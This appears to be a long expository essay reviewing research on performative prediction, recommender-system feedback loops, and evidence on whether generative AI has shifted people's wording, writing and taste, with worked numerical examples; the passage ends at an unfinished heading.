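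Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that performative risk can be lowered by learning, which means fitting the audience as it is, or by steering, which means changing the audience to suit the model better. If the developer tested 2.4 on the audience that the app has at 2, the loss would rise from 0.60 to 0.76, but once the audience had adapted, the loss would fall to 0.56. Ordinary retraining would reject the change and, if someone made it anyway, would gradually undo it. But a company that tried different versions on different users, and kept whichever version had the lowest loss once its users had adapted, could end up at 2.4 without anyone intending to make people more alike.

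The difference here is small, but it can be arbitrarily large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the stable model is the worst one available. For the comedy app, suppose that taste starts at 0 and moves three quarters of the way to whatever style the app supplies. The company earns the product of taste and style, because strong jokes pay off with people who like them, but making jokes of style $\theta$ costs it $\theta^2/2$. At a style of 2, taste is 1.5 and the profit is 1. Retraining on these users gives a style of 1.5, which would raise the profit to 1.125 if taste stayed at 1.5. Once the company adopts that style, though, taste falls to 1.125 and the profit to about 0.56. Each later retraining also lowers the profit when it was predicted to raise it, and both style and profit shrink toward 0.

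Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear their own ideas repeated and so find no reason to doubt them. The comparison fits a company that judges its jokes only by the reactions of people who have heard them for years.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

If a small change in a forecast can make the outcome jump, there may be no forecast that matches the outcome it produces. For example, if a video app promotes every clip that it gives at least a 50% chance of success, raising a forecast from just below 50% to 50% can greatly increase how many people see the clip. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that, even without such jumps, a single stable model can be very hard to compute when predictions strongly influence outcomes. Choosing at random among several models or forecasts can avoid both problems.

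Perdomo (2025) uses this method to answer Morgenstern in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always find forecasts that are calibrated to within any chosen margin, however abruptly people react to them. It makes forecasts one at a time and chooses each so that past errors can't build up in one direction. To make its final forecasts, it picks at random among the rules it used along the way. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many subgroups, such as teenagers or people who like puns, and finding them often takes little more data than it would if forecasts didn't affect outcomes.

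The proof assumes that a forecast changes only the outcome it predicts, not which clips people make or who watches them. On a real video app, a forecast might change both.

Perdomo then shows that calibration may not be worth having. His example is abstract, but it could describe an app that announces the chance that a viewer will laugh at a clip. Viewers are so suggestible that the true chance ends up one percentage point above any announcement of up to 50%, and one point below any higher announcement. No single announcement is accurate, since 50% leads to 51% and 51% leads to 50%. But the app can alternate at random between 50% and slightly more than 50%. Viewers then laugh half the time on average, so the forecasts are calibrated in practice.

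They are also useless, with an average squared error of 0.25, the worst any forecast can do here. If the app announced 0% every time, 1% of viewers would laugh and the error would be 0.01. If it always announced 100%, then 99% would laugh and the error would again be 0.01. Both of these forecasts are off by one percentage point, but they are far more accurate than the calibrated one.

Rewarding accuracy alone also does not favor a room where nearly everyone laughs over one where nearly nobody does. A developer who prefers laughter has to add that preference to the loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that a loss can reward favorable outcomes as well as accurate predictions. The app would then announce 100%, which would be as much an advertisement as a forecast.

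### How much a company can steer

A small blog that forecasts next year's fashions has little effect on them, while a platform that chooses what millions of people see may have a lot. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure the difference by the largest average change that a company could cause in people's data:

$$P = \max_{a \in A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(z_i,\, z_i^{a})\,]$$

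Here $A$ is the set of actions open to the company, and $n$ is the number of people. Person $i$'s current data is $z_i$, the data would be $z_i^{a}$ after action $a$, and $d$ measures the distance between the two. If the comedy app can change its style by at most 0.4, $e$ is 0.5, and everyone's taste moves equally, then the app's performative power is 0.2. If it had no influence, its power would be zero, and it could do no better than fit people's existing taste. More generally, Hardt and colleagues prove that the most a company can gain by steering people, compared with learning from existing data, is proportional to its power.

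The people in the formula can also be creators. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform could reward channels for making consistent videos, because the popularity of such videos is easier to predict. In their market model, a monopoly has the most power, and personalization increases that power. Competition reduces it, and two companies whose services are perfect substitutes have none, because people can switch instead of adapting. Comedy apps are unlikely to be perfect substitutes, since people have favorite performers and know what their friends watch.

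An outsider can estimate a minimum for this power by measuring how many more clicks an item gets when it moves up a list. The estimate assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's, which was false in the Music Lab worlds with visible download counts. It also measures only power over clicks, and a company might easily change what people click on without changing what they like.

The measure also doesn't show whether steering is bad. If an app teaches its users to enjoy absurd jokes, they may well be glad of it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two views contrasted by the philosopher Khosrowi. One holds that the effects of predictions can be good, and the other that they should be counteracted. Khosrowi rejects both, because the first may let people's values undermine a model's credibility and the second may sacrifice real benefits.

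### Memory, delay and rivals

In the basic model, people react to each new system as if it were the first, so they can't get bored. The model can't represent audience A, which loved the fridge joke but stopped laughing after a year of imitations. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extended version in which the next data depend on the current data as well as on the system in use.

Predictions that would otherwise swing ever more widely can settle if people's taste changes slowly. For the users who move away from what the app supplies, with $e = -1.5$, this happens when their taste moves only halfway to its new level before each retraining. The app's predictions then go from 0 to 1, 0.25, 0.44 and 0.39, and settle at 0.4.

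The basic model also has only one company. If a rival had half the influence and never changed its style, the first app's own influence would be −0.75, and its retraining would settle. If the rival also retrained on the same users, both apps would soon supply the same style, and the swings would return. Each app would have less power to steer, but the combined feedback would be as strong as it was with one company. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work that found competing systems do settle together under suitable conditions.

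A single scale can't represent new categories either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework leaves out what the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping effects, in which classifying people creates and changes the categories. Something similar could happen if a music service invented a genre label and bands started writing for it.

The greatest gap is in the evidence. There is no published value of $e$ for jokes or coats, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded how data change across a series of real deployments. Researchers therefore mostly test their methods on simulated reactions.

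Ordinary records may not reveal whether a prediction has changed what it predicts. If an app always predicts success for slapstick and always promotes it, its data can't show whether people watch slapstick because they like it or because it is at the top of the screen. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that the two explanations can be impossible to separate when the same work always gets the same prediction. One solution is to add some randomness to the predictions and record them, so that similar clips sometimes get different treatment.

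## What recommender systems show about shifting taste

Video apps, music services and online shops run this kind of loop all the time. A recommender system predicts how much each user will like each item and shows the user the items with the highest predictions. It records what the user plays, buys or skips, and the company regularly retrains it on those records.

Suppose an app starts showing Maya more slapstick, and within three months slapstick goes from a tenth of what she watches to half. Studies often merge three possible changes. Her exposure has changed, so she may be watching more slapstick just because the app shows her more of it. The app's record of her taste has probably changed too, so that it now lists her as a slapstick fan, whether or not she is one. And she may have undergone a preference shift, meaning she likes slapstick more than she used to and would also choose it on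 another app. Her viewing history could look the same in all three cases.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of film recommendations, starting with about a million ratings by 6,040 people. In each round, the simulated users accepted some of the recommended films, which then became part of their profiles. The mix of genres in the profiles drifted further and further from the original mix. Women's profiles drifted more than men's and came to resemble the overall population's, probably because men had supplied three quarters of the ratings.

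Mansoury and colleagues note that this is a change in how the system represents people's preferences, not in the preferences themselves. The simulation could hardly have shown a change in preferences, because its users chose films by their position in the list and had no taste in genres that could change.

### A hundred simulated users

An influential simulation gave its users tastes but kept them fixed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, created 100 users who each chose one item per round, while ten new items arrived every round. A user chose the item with the highest value of

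$$n^{-0.8} \times (\text{the enjoyment the user expects from it})$$

where $n$ is the item's place in the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as enjoyable as the one in first place to beat it. Users could also foresee about 98% of the enjoyment an item would give them, so recommendations had a strong pull on them but very little to teach them.

The researchers wanted to measure homogenization, which in their study means that users' choices become more like one another's. They used the Jaccard index, the number of items that two users have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen:

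$$J(u,v) = \frac{|D_u \cap D_v|}{|D_u \cup D_v|}$$

If two people have each watched ten films and have four in common, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is good, since people with the same taste should often enjoy the same things. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each pair's overlap with the overlap they would have had under an ideal system that knew everyone's true taste.

When Chaney and colleagues trained each system only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained the systems every round, overlap rose above the ideal level under all of them except one that recommended items at random, and it kept rising without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who enjoyed themselves less than they would have under the ideal system also tended to have more excess overlap with their nearest neighbor. The researchers suggest that people with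 unusual tastes may lose most, because a simple model of preferences describes their tastes poorly.

These losses show that choices can become more alike even when nobody's taste changes. They are measured against a system that no company could build, so we can't conclude from them that users would have been better off without recommendations.

### Which users to compare

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months rebuilding this simulation and found that its main result depended on how users were paired. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with the most similar person according to the recommender's estimates. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead, a difference of one line of code. With these pairs, two of the systems made users less alike than the ideal system did, and the ideal system made them far more alike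 than random recommendations did.

Winecoff and colleagues consider both measures reasonable. But the first compares people whom the system already treats as alike, so some of their overlap comes from how the pairs were chosen. The second compares people who really are alike, to see whether they end up choosing the same things.

Part of the original result stands despite the critique, because Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random and found that every system except the one recommending at random still produced more overlap than the ideal. If both results hold, recommendations made randomly paired users too similar and people with the same taste not similar enough. This could happen if a system sends two fans of absurd comedy many of the mainstream clips everybody gets and misses the absurd ones both would love. Poor fit to people's tastes would then be as much of a problem as sameness.

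"Homogenization" can also mean that one person's choices narrow over time. Winecoff and colleagues describe another simulation, by Aridor and colleagues, in which recommendations kept each user's choices from narrowing but made different users more alike.

### Correcting the record

If the feedback loop distorts the record of people's responses, a developer can try to correct for it. Suppose the app had a 90% chance of showing Maya a certain slapstick clip and a 10% chance of showing her a certain piece of wordplay, and she rated both. The training data will contain far more responses to items like the slapstick clip. A standard correction weights each response by one divided by the probability of showing the item, so her slapstick rating counts about 1.1 times and her wordplay rating ten times. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan,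 2022) extends this method to systems that never recommend the same item to a user twice. In one simulated test, the extended method reduced the average squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction reduced it to 1.90.

Krauth and colleagues also tested whether feedback makes recommendations more alike, by comparing a system trained on responses to its own recommendations with one trained on responses to randomly chosen items. In a simulation based on real film ratings, feedback made users' recommendations more similar to one another, and the correction reduced that similarity. In the simulated world that Chaney and colleagues had designed, feedback made the recommendations less similar, and the correction made them more similar. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce homogenization, and that the type of algorithm and the amount of data can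 matter more than feedback does.

The basic method assumes that a person would respond to the same item in the same way at any time. If slapstick had really grown on Maya, it would treat her old and new ratings as evidence about a single fixed taste. (Krauth and colleagues describe how a developer could let tastes vary over time, but they don't test this.)

### What Netflix viewers did

Simulated users follow whatever rules their designers give them, so experiments on real platforms are more convincing. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which Netflix put users into eight groups of about a million each for five weeks. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of some others. The researchers used the results to test a statistical model of viewing that they had fitted to data from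 early 2025. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with how they switched in the experiment.

They then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with one of three simpler ones. The most sophisticated of the three, matrix factorization, infers people's tastes from patterns in who watched what.

| Replacement | Change in viewing | Change in concentration | Change in Gini coefficient |
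|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Concentration here is the sum of the squared market shares, which depends mostly on the biggest hits. A 42.5% rise is equivalent to going from 100 equally popular titles to about 70. The Gini coefficient hardly changes, so a study that reported only that measure would not have shown most of the shift.

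By these estimates, Netflix's current system produces almost as much collective variety as random recommendations would, which is evidence that personalization doesn't have to push everyone toward the same few hits. But the figures come from the model and not directly from the experiment, and the researchers didn't tune the matrix factorization they compared with Netflix's system. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

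The model also shows why viewing is an unreliable guide to taste. People who get a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than the average user would be without one. The model attributes 51% of this gap to these people being more likely to watch the title anyway. The recommendation accounts for the other 49%, with 7% being the effect it would have on an average user and 42% coming from its stronger effect on the people Netflix chose. A system that treated every view as a sign of existing taste would therefore overestimate how much these viewers had wanted the title.

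Zielnicki and colleagues' model updates its estimate of a user's preferences with everything the user watches, which helps it predict the next choice. Someone who watches a dating show may then be more likely to watch another, either because the first one gave her a taste for them or because she had always liked them. The researchers wanted to predict what people would watch and didn't try to separate these explanations.

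### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

A platform's record of its users can keep affecting what they see after a change in exposure has ended. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes the experiment that came with it. For a random tenth of users, the app raised the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

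During the campaign, late-night use in the first group was almost 15% higher than in the second, and total use was 2% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the app's estimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos was too low. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. Their responses to the reminders provided new data, and the app adjusted their feeds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9% and the share going to anime by 2.5%, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos tended to gain more. Users didn't watch more live streams, which a different part of the app supplies, so they probably hadn't just become fonder of the app as a whole.

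This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, much less than games, which is odd if the app had detected a hidden demand for celebrities. If late-night feeds contain more games and anime anyway, the extra hours of late-night use could have changed the mix without any change in the record. The estimated effect of the reminder is also surprisingly large. Among people who received one because of the experiment, late-night use rose by 93% after a single clip that generally lasted under 30 seconds.

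Even if the app did update its record, the update wouldn't show whether the taste was new. Luo and colleagues assume that users had liked such videos all along, but the clips could also have created some of the interest that the app then detected.

### When each person's range widens and the crowd's narrows

Research on Spotify suggests that people can consume more while their choices become less varied. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2020, one led by Anderson and the other by Holtz, as evidence that recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to over time. Zielnicki and colleagues cite the Holtz study as showing that personalized recommendations also increased consumption.

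Other studies have found that recommendations increase the variety in what each person chooses but concentrate the group's choices on fewer items, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose ten people each listen only to a different obscure band, and a recommender then leads them all to spend half their listening time on the same hit band. Each person now listens to two bands instead of one, but the hit band gets half of all the listening, when no band used to get more than a tenth. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on Amazon purchases. Most of the gain in individual variety went to people who bought a lot.

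Their 2026 paper adds data from the music site Last.fm and simulates two years of choices under eight recommenders. The researchers varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always. They measured individual variety by the Gini coefficient of each person's choices, which is lower when the choices are spread more evenly. By the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more even choices, especially on Last.fm. But purchases across all Amazon users usually became more concentrated. Under one recommender, the Gini coefficient for the whole market was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. Collective variety changed much less on Last.fm.

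Barlacchi and colleagues then followed the simulated users over time and found that individual variety declined no matter how often users followed recommendations. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is illusory. That seems too strong, because variety also declined among users who never followed a recommendation. Part of the decline must therefore come from something else, probably the rule for unaided choices, which drew 40% of the options from a user's own past favorites and another 40% from overall bestsellers. The effect of recommendations is the difference between users who follow them and users who don't at the same point in time. By that comparison, recommendations mostly increased individual variety.

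The measure has its own problem because it reflects only how evenly people divide their choices among the items they have tried. Someone who plays two artists 50 times each has a Gini coefficient of 0, the best possible score. If she instead plays those two artists 40 times each and 20 others once each, her coefficient rises to 0.71, which counts as much less variety even though she has heard 20 more artists.

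### From clicks to taste

The evidence that recommendations change what people choose is strong, because Netflix and the short-video app randomly varied what people saw. The evidence that the loop changes a system's record of people is weaker but still good. Retraining on new choices is bound to change the record, and feeds on the short-video app stayed different for weeks. Neither experiment shows whether anyone's taste changed, because the researchers measured what people did on the platform and didn't test their taste anywhere else before and after.

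A change in behavior can last after the intervention ends without being a preference shift. If Maya still watches more slapstick two months after the app stops promoting it, the reason may be that the app's record still lists her as a fan. Her choices where that record has no influence, such as on a new account or another company's app, would be better evidence. If they were the same as before the promotion, her taste probably hadn't changed much. If they had moved toward slapstick, and the choices of similar people who hadn't seen the promotion had not, a preference shift would be a serious possibility.

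### People who don't know what they like

Even then, Maya might have discovered a taste she already had. *How do you know you won't like it* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) develops a theory of how people learn their own preferences from experience. In the model, each experience is a bundle of features, and a person's enjoyment of it is the sum of each feature's value to her, a known baseline and random noise. She can't observe the feature values directly, so she estimates them from everything she has tried.

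For example, suppose slapstick adds 3 points to Maya's enjoyment of a film and a certain star adds nothing, but she believes slapstick adds 1 and the star adds 2. If the app shows her only slapstick films with that star, she expects 3 points from each and gets 3 on average, so nothing corrects her mistake. A slapstick film without him would give her about 3 points when she expected 1, and she would start to realize that she had been enjoying the slapstick rather than the star.

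The mix of her past experiences determines how precisely she can know her own taste. If each row of a matrix $X$ lists the features of one experience, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the uncertainty of her estimates $\hat\beta$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) = \sigma^2 (X^{\top}X)^{-1}$$

Suppose she has seen 100 films, of which 99 had both slapstick and the star and one had slapstick alone. The formula gives her estimate of slapstick a variance of $\sigma^2$, the same as if she had seen only the film without the star. If she had instead seen 50 films with only slapstick and 50 with only the star, the variance would be $\sigma^2/50$.

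Della Lena and colleagues prove that a company can slow this learning even if it knows nothing about a person's tastes. The most effective way is to keep offering the combinations that already dominate her experience. A recommender that favors popular items may do this without anyone intending it. Breaking up the usual combinations speeds up the learning.

In this theory, people's true tastes never change, but their beliefs about those tastes do, and so do their choices. Maya could therefore sincerely say in a survey that she doesn't care for slapstick and be wrong. Asking her to watch and then rate unfamiliar clips would test her taste better than asking what she likes.

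Because the theory assumes fixed tastes, it also can't represent a joke that wears out or a style that people come to enjoy only after a while. Someone who loves absurd comedy after fifty clips may have discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one. Her ratings of the first few clips could help distinguish the two. If she enjoyed them more than she expected, she probably already had the taste, but if she disliked them and later enjoyed very similar ones, her taste probably changed.

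## Whether generative AI has shifted language and taste

Generative AI could change taste differently from recommenders, which choose among existing works, because it makes new works and helps people make their own. For this to happen, its outputs would have to share a style, people would have to adopt that style when they work with it and keep it when they work alone, and audiences would have to come to prefer it. There is strong evidence that models share a style, and good evidence that work made with them picks up their wording. The evidence is mixed on whether people keep the style when they work alone, and there is almost none on whether audiences have come to like it more.

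Most of the research concerns words, because they are easy to count. Different models often give the same answers to open-ended requests, and they overuse similar words in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the published ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with that meaning were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. The overlap between models varied, with GPT-4.1 mini's English ranking of overused words correlating at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only 0.46 with Gemini's.

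### Stories, essays and code made with AI

In the best-known experiment on AI-assisted writers, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some people plot ideas from a language model before they wrote a story. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike. *Epitome* (2025) describes a replication in which the least creative writers gained most. One AI idea improved the stories, while five made them less varied as a group.

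The similarity may be largely due to how the researchers generated the ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) points out that Doshi and Hauser used the same prompt each time. It reports a version of the experiment with deliberately varied AI ideas, and the results supported the paper's hypothesis that the similarity comes from the ideas people receive, not from working with AI as such.

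Other ways of combining people and AI also avoided the loss of variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, of AI models, or of both produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network's stories were the most varied at first but became less varied, while the mixed network's stories started with low variety and ended as the most varied. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) found that when people still helped with the ideas and outlines, the stories' genres were not significantly more similar than those of stories written without AI.

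AI can also change a text that a person has already written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft using an expert's comments, and the researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. The models made larger changes than the students and shifted the essays in the same direction, while the students' changes varied. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. One student had written that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the perks didn't outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, reversed the student's reasoning by writing that America wasn't ready because the drawbacks didn't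 outweigh the benefits.

This is a clean comparison of how people and models edit a draft, but no writer could reject the models' edits. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Those who had it write much of their essay were 69% more likely than the control group to end up neutral. Their essays also clustered together, while those of lighter users resembled the control group's. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most likely to let it write for them. Randomly assigning access to the model doesn't rule this out.

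### Converging words, diverging ideas

Two writers can use the same phrases to make opposite points, so similar wording doesn't prove similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) separated wording from thinking by studying computer code. He collected 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions.

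He began with a choice that hardly matters. Programs that use random numbers often start from a fixed "seed" so that others can reproduce the results, and programmers have long liked 42, the answer to everything in Douglas Adams's novel. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the programs with a seed used it, and the share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a month. It then rose by about 1.2 points a month and reached 91.9% in May 2026. (Burtch gives the later rise as 0.92 points, but in his regression that is the amount added to the earlier trend.)

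For the rest of the code, he measured the average distance between programs in the same contest, both by their literal text and by embeddings meant to capture what the code was trying to do. The distance in text was about 0.78 at ChatGPT's release, and its trend then turned down by 0.0017 a month, or about 9% over three and a half years. The distance in approach showed no significant change. People who had competed before ChatGPT also came to write more similar code, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

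Burtch concludes that AI has standardized how contestants express their solutions but not the strategies behind them. The claim about strategies is less certain. His estimate for approach is compatible with a downward turn of up to 0.0021 a month, which is steeper than the one he found for text. Contests with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, though the link was about half as strong as for text. However, a second measure, the number of independent directions the programs in a contest covered, fell for text and held steady for approach, which supports his conclusion.

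His explanation is that people tell the assistant what they care about and leave the rest to its defaults. A Kaggle contestant specifies the algorithm and lets the model name the variables. Similarly, someone who asks for a joke about her landlord's parrot leaves the phrasing to the model. Phrasing matters little in code but may be most of what an audience judges in a joke, so this kind of convergence would harm comedy more than Kaggle.

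### Telling adoption from pasting

Juzek also measured how often words that AI overuses appear in published news, comparing 2020–2021 with 2023–2024 in a sample of 298 million lines. For each language he tracked the 20 words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most, along with 20 that it used about as often as journalists did. The overused words became 15.1% more common on average, and the others 4.5% less common. Use of the overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese. The mix of news sites in the data changes from year to year, which may account for some of these changes. Some of the words had been rising slowly before 2022.

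A journalist who pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT leaves the same trace in these data as one who has picked up its vocabulary. Research papers have the same problem. Authors' native languages leave faint marks on their English, and *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that these marks have weakened since language models arrived. Having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened the marks even more than that, so direct use of the tools alone could explain the change.

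Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing because speakers can't paste in AI-generated text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after. Twenty words that AI overuses became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. But only five of the 20 rose significantly, "realm" and "crucial" fell, and "align" may have risen because guests were talking about AI alignment.

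*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger sample, since extended to April 2026. It covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier labeled as spontaneous. The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and that together had closely tracked "delve" before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% above this estimate in science and technology podcasts (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It was only 9% above in a general sample and 7% below in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT overuses most, 28 rose. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with a false, earlier release date.

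They also tested the effect directly in an experiment where 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference, though the experiment can't show whether it would last until the next day.

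### When the assistant is taken away

Two studies followed students for longer and reached different results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay about it. Access to AI raised by 22 percentage points the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the difference was 0.7 points and not statistically significant. The AI group's essays were no more alike than the control group's in either session.

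*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. These students' performance improved, then returned to its starting level when they worked without ChatGPT on days 7 and 30. Their ideas also became more alike and remained so.

Both results may be right. Liu and colleagues' students used ChatGPT for days and had to come up with ideas, while Contractor and Reyes's had one short session and had to explain facts. In the second study, AI never made the essays more alike, so there was no similarity to persist. Still, 61 students is a small sample to support the claim that AI permanently narrows people's ideas. People seem able to keep using a word after the conversation where they picked it up, but the evidence for a lasting change in how they write or think is much weaker.

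### A model of authors who share an assistant

If people do drift toward an assistant's style, the long-run result depends on how its developer updates it. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work this out mathematically. They describe author $i$'s style as a list $p_i$ of how often the author uses each feature of language. The author has a preferred style $r_i$, the assistant has a style $q$, and each round of writing changes the author's style to

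$$p_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i + \alpha_i\,[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\, q]$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how fast the author adapts and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the author conforms. If the assistant never changes, the author's style ends up at $(1-\lambda_i)r_i + \lambda_i q$, a weighted average of the two styles.

Suppose Ines likes to open 10% of her jokes with a question, Omar likes to open 50% of his that way, and the assistant does it 80% of the time. Both authors have a $\lambda$ of one half.

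| Assistant | Ines | Omar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Shared, never updated | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Shared, retrained on both authors' jokes | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Retrained and partly personalized | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

When authors share an assistant, retraining it on their text moves it to their average preference, 30%, but leaves the gap between authors as narrow as before. Personalization widens the gap because each author's assistant learns partly from that author. If $\rho$ is the share of new training text that comes from the author (two thirds in the last row), the original gap is multiplied by $(1-\lambda)/(1-\rho\lambda)$. With full personalization, the gap doesn't shrink at all. In simulations with 100 authors, the measure of diversity was three times as high with full personalization (0.171) as with none (0.057).

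Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose how much to conform. Sounding like the assistant makes a writer easier to read, but it also makes other writers less distinctive, and the writer has no reason to take that effect into account. Suppose being easy to read has a weight of 3, while keeping one's own style and standing out from other writers each have a weight of 1. Writers then move two thirds of the way to the assistant's style, although they would be better off as a group if each moved only halfway. If nobody values standing out, this gap disappears and conformity is just useful standardization.

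These results come from assumptions rather than data on real authors. In the model, authors can ignore the assistant or move toward it, but they can't move away from it. Their preferred styles also never change, so the model can only describe changes in how people write, not in what they like.

### Avoiding the machine's style

Some people seem to be moving away from the word "delve". In the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied, its use peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level they expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology and 35% in the general sample. Anderson and colleagues report a similar decline in the abstracts of medical papers, from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025.

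By then the press and social media had made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI. Speakers may have dropped it to avoid that association, much as students stopped wearing wristbands once their geeky neighbors wore them. But OpenAI's newer models had also stopped overusing the word, and when they edit text they now use it less than people do. The decline could therefore have come from people imitating the newer models or from people avoiding the language of the older ones. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed common in the podcasts, which is consistent with avoidance if listeners never learned to associate those words with AI.

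*Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) finds a similar rise and fall in a measure based on how predictable a text is to language models. It treats a rise as a sign of convergence toward AI-era writing. The measure rose by 23% in social media and 15% in formal writing in early 2023, then fell from its peak by 18% and 12%, respectively. The paper attributes the reversal to writers avoiding a stigmatized style, but their motives can't be determined from this measure.

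Not all writers avoid habits associated with AI. Many readers treat the em dash as a mark of AI, yet *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that it has become more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports the same for congressional press releases from 2021 to 2025.

People may avoid pictures because they are labeled as AI more than because of how they look. *Beauty Is Human* asked 11,123 people to name a favorite among 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% picked an AI picture, slightly below the 52% expected from random choice, compared with 60% of those most in favor. When their favorite was by AI, the hostile group were also more likely than the others to believe a human had made it.

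### Whether audiences like it more

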